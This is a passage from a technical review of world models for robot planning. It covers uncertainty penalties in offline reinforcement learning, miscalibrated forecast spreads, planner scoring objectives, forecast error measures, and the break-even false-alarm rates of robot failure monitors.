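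Later methods build on both. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a penalty where the model is reliable and ends the rollout where it isn't. *WOMBET* (2026) puts the penalty inside a planner that generates training data for a new task. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses no explicit penalty. It notes that researchers have interpreted the penalty as aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty, or both. The difference matters on a rough table, where an aleatoric penalty would discourage pushes with random outcomes even when the model predicts the distribution of those outcomes well.

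*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows the penalty's effect in RWM-U's training setup for the ANYmal D robot. Without a penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. Larger penalty weights brought imagined and simulated rewards closer together but lowered the imagined reward.

### When the reported uncertainty is the wrong size

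A penalty can favour the wrong plan if the model understates its uncertainty more for some plans than for others. Suppose plan A has a predicted return of 10 and a reported spread of 0.1, and plan B has a predicted return of 9 and a reported spread of 0.2. Suppose also that A's spread is too small by a factor of 31, as in the RWM-U audit over 100 steps, and B's by a factor of 6.6, as in the same audit after one step.

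| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | 10 | 9 |
| Reported spread | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Score at $\lambda = 1$ | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| Corrected spread | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Corrected score at $\lambda = 1$ | 6.9 | 7.7 |

Correcting the spreads changes the choice from A to B. Raising the weight $\lambda$ without correcting them would not have done so, because A has both the higher return and the smaller reported spread, which makes it the choice at every positive $\lambda$.

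The units are simplified, because the audit's factors apply to predicted joint positions, velocities and similar quantities, and errors in those don't translate directly into errors in the return. The reversal also depends on A's forecast reaching much further ahead than B's. If both covered the same number of steps, the same factor would apply to both spreads and A would still be the better choice.

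*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make penalised policies perform worse. Engineers should therefore correct the forecast spread at each horizon before tuning the penalty weight.

### Accurate forecasts and failed tasks

Even a good forecast doesn't help a planner that scores it badly. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studied a reproduction of LeWM on the two-room task with a doorway. After 15 prediction steps, which cover 75 steps in the environment, the model's error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. The planner looked five prediction steps ahead, well within this range. It reached 94% of goals 25 environment steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

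The cause was the planner's score, the squared distance between the predicted and goal latent states. The score rises with the true distance up to about 80 units, levels off, and falls slightly beyond about 120. A planner far from the goal can therefore improve its score by moving away, and in 26 of the 37 failures the agent finished further from the goal than it started. Singh then changed only the score.

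| What the planner minimises | Goals reached, 100 steps away |
|---|---|
| Squared distance between latent states | 26% |
| Distance between positions that a linear probe reads from the latent states | 88% |
| Predicted number of steps to the goal | 98% |

A small network learned to predict the number of steps between two frames of a recording. It predicted straight-line distance less well than the probe but led to better plans, probably because it took the wall into account. For points the same straight-line distance apart, its predicted step count averaged 24% higher when the wall lay between them.

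Which score works best depends on the model. With the originally released LeWM weights, the probe raised success from 14% to 70%, while the step-counting network reached 34%. That model's predictions drift further from real latent states, and the network generalizes less well to unfamiliar states than a linear probe does. Each figure comes from 50 trials in one simple environment, so other tasks may have a different bottleneck.

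Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same World, Different Knowledge*, found that the choice of error measure changed the conclusion. They simulated a drone that plans its flight with a model of its own dynamics, and gave the model wrong values for the drone's mass and thrust without changing the drone or the model's weights.

| Values given to the model | Median position error after 20 steps | Successful flights out of 100 |
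|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.2 cm | 69 |
| Mass 10% too low, thrust 10% too high | 74.7 cm | 17 |
| Mass 10% too high, thrust 10% too low | 61.0 cm | 8 |

The last condition had a lower median error than the second but led to fewer successes. Ranking the two conditions by the size of their largest errors gives the correct order. The median doesn't depend on how bad the worst forecasts are, but a single bad forecast can be enough to crash a drone.

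Min and colleagues also compared four models that all had correct inputs. Their median errors ranged from 2.6 to 32.8 centimetres, but all four succeeded in 68 or 69 of 100 scenes. Accuracy may still matter, because only 14 scenes could reveal a difference. Across eight versions of the system, 63 scenes always succeeded and 23 always failed. For one of the models, obstacle detection was a bigger problem than forecast accuracy. With perfect knowledge of the free space around it, its crashes fell from 21 to 4, although most of those flights ran out of time instead.

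Better forecasts may also fail to improve a trained policy. In the ANYmal D experiments, one world model's rollouts stayed coherent for 160 steps while another's collapsed, but the policies trained in the two models did not clearly differ. Rough forecasts can still be good enough. Cui and colleagues' DREAMSTEER improved a robot's success even though its scores for imagined clips only roughly matched its scores for real ones. The scores only had to rank the candidates available at one moment.

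Success at a task is equally weak evidence about the forecasts. Developers often train language-model agents to predict their next observation, hoping this will improve their actions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied such agents on household tasks in a text game. They rewarded one agent for matching the true next observation, another for matching an observation from a different moment, and a third according to a coin flip.

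| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| Match with the true next observation | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Match with an observation from another moment | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Coin flip | 53% | 30% | 87% |

The second agent learned to make wrong predictions but still did almost as well as the first. When the game no longer listed the allowed actions, the second agent succeeded in one attempt 15% of the time, compared with 9% for the first. All three trained agents got stuck in loops much less often than the untrained one, so much of the benefit came from training itself rather than from knowledge of the environment. These agents don't search through rollouts, so the result doesn't mean that a planner can do without accurate forecasts.

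Wang and colleagues recommend a more direct test of a planner's model. The engineer takes one starting state and a fixed set of plans, and evaluates every plan both in the world model and in an independent simulator or a controlled physical setup. The result is the selection regret,

$$
U(\tau^*) - U(\hat\tau),
$$

where $U$ is a plan's value according to the independent evaluation, $\tau^*$ is the best feasible plan and $\hat\tau$ the one that the world model prefers. If the best push would leave the block 2 millimetres from its mark and the chosen one leaves it 10 millimetres away, the regret is 8 millimetres, however good the decoded pictures look. They also recommend counting how often the model calls an unsafe plan safe, and the reverse.

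### What the model, the planner and the fallback must do

Wang and colleagues require the model to report its uncertainty and the planner to use it. When uncertainty exceeds the range engineers have tested, the system must observe again, shorten its planning horizon or switch to a fallback. Engineers should check the uncertainty at every depth of a rollout, and compare its level in unfamiliar but harmless scenes with its level just before a failure. If the estimate rises for every new tablecloth but stays low when the forecast for a slippery table is wrong, the robot would stop unnecessarily and continue when it should stop.

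The planner needs a fallback for when no candidate is safe enough, such as stopping the arm or returning it to a safe position. The fallback should rely partly on different sensors from the planner's. If they share a camera that has lost sight of the block, both will fail.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what engineers should specify for each condition they monitor. For the pushing robot, the assumption might be that the block stays within 8 millimetres of its forecast position. The signal is the distance between the predicted and observed positions, measured five times a second. When that distance exceeds 8 millimetres, the arm must stop within a tenth of a second, and only the operator may restart it.

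The deadline is easy to underestimate. If a block slides at 200 millimetres a second, and the system takes 0.2 seconds to raise an alarm and 0.1 to stop the arm, the block travels 60 millimetres before the arm stops. Planning can take far longer. DREAMSTEER needs about 13 seconds to compare 13 candidate actions, which is acceptable while the objects are still but too slow once one starts to slide.

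### Missed failures and false alarms

There is little evidence on how well robots perform when they stop because of a world model's own uncertainty. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the gap between predicted and observed motion revealed unexpected forces on a real quadcopter, but it didn't test whether the alarm came early enough for the quadcopter to recover. Monitors that use other signals give some idea of what rates are achievable.

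*RoboMonitor* (2026), which learns predictive features of a task, was part of a system that completed 39 of 40 simulated sorting trials and 35 of 40 real packing trials. In simulation, it detected 11 of 12 failures, and all 11 attempted recoveries succeeded. On the real robot, it detected 15 of 18 failures, and 13 of 15 attempted recoveries succeeded. The monitor never triggered a recovery by mistake, but with only 80 trials, the true rate of such mistakes could still be almost 4% per trial.

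Even a rate that low may be too high. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate when it pays to stop a robot and start the task again. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that fail, $d$ the share of failures that the monitor detects, and $f$ the share of successful attempts that it interrupts. An early stop saves the time that the robot would have wasted on a failing attempt, while a false alarm costs a reset and a new attempt. The two balance when

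$$
p\,d\,S = (1-p)\,f\,L,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{L},
$$

where $S$ is the average saving per detected failure and $L$ the average loss per false alarm. Above $f^*$, the robot would do better without the monitor.

Suppose one push in ten fails, and a reset takes 60 seconds. A failed push lasts 20 seconds and a successful one 10, and the monitor detects 80% of failures after 5 seconds. Each detected failure saves 15 seconds. A false alarm costs the reset plus a new attempt, less the 5 seconds that the interrupted push still needed. Counting the chance that the new attempt also fails, this comes to about 74 seconds. The break-even rate is then

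$$
f^* = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\cdot\frac{0.8 \times 15}{74} \approx 1.8\%.
$$

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested monitors on two robot policies in simulation. Even a monitor that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it interrupted no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. A simple monitor tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate made the robot slower overall than no monitor. The real monitors scored better in 61 of 75 comparisons using standard measures of detection and timing, but none was worth using in any of the 15 comparisons that weighed benefits against drawbacks.

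*ReAP* (2026) compares failure monitors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful attempts left alone. A monitor that catches every failure and interrupts 10% of successful attempts scores 95%, although its false-alarm rate is several times the break-even rate in the example.

False alarms are also hard to count, because once a robot is stopped, no one can observe what it would have done otherwise. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that an alarm isn't false just because the intervention prevented the failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues solved this by returning the simulator to earlier moments and trying each response, over 128,000 times in all. In one set of 66 failed attempts, only 14 had a moment from which the policy had a reasonable chance of succeeding if it continued. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also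 pause, release the object and pull back before continuing. In other settings the same manoeuvre made recovery less likely, so a fallback needs to be tested with the policy it will be used with.

These break-even rates assume that a failure only wastes time. Suppose instead that a failed push breaks something, that the damage is as bad as ten resets, and that a timely alarm prevents it. The same calculation then gives a break-even rate of about 39%, so a monitor that would only slow down a robot pushing wooden blocks could be well worth using on a robot that handles glass.
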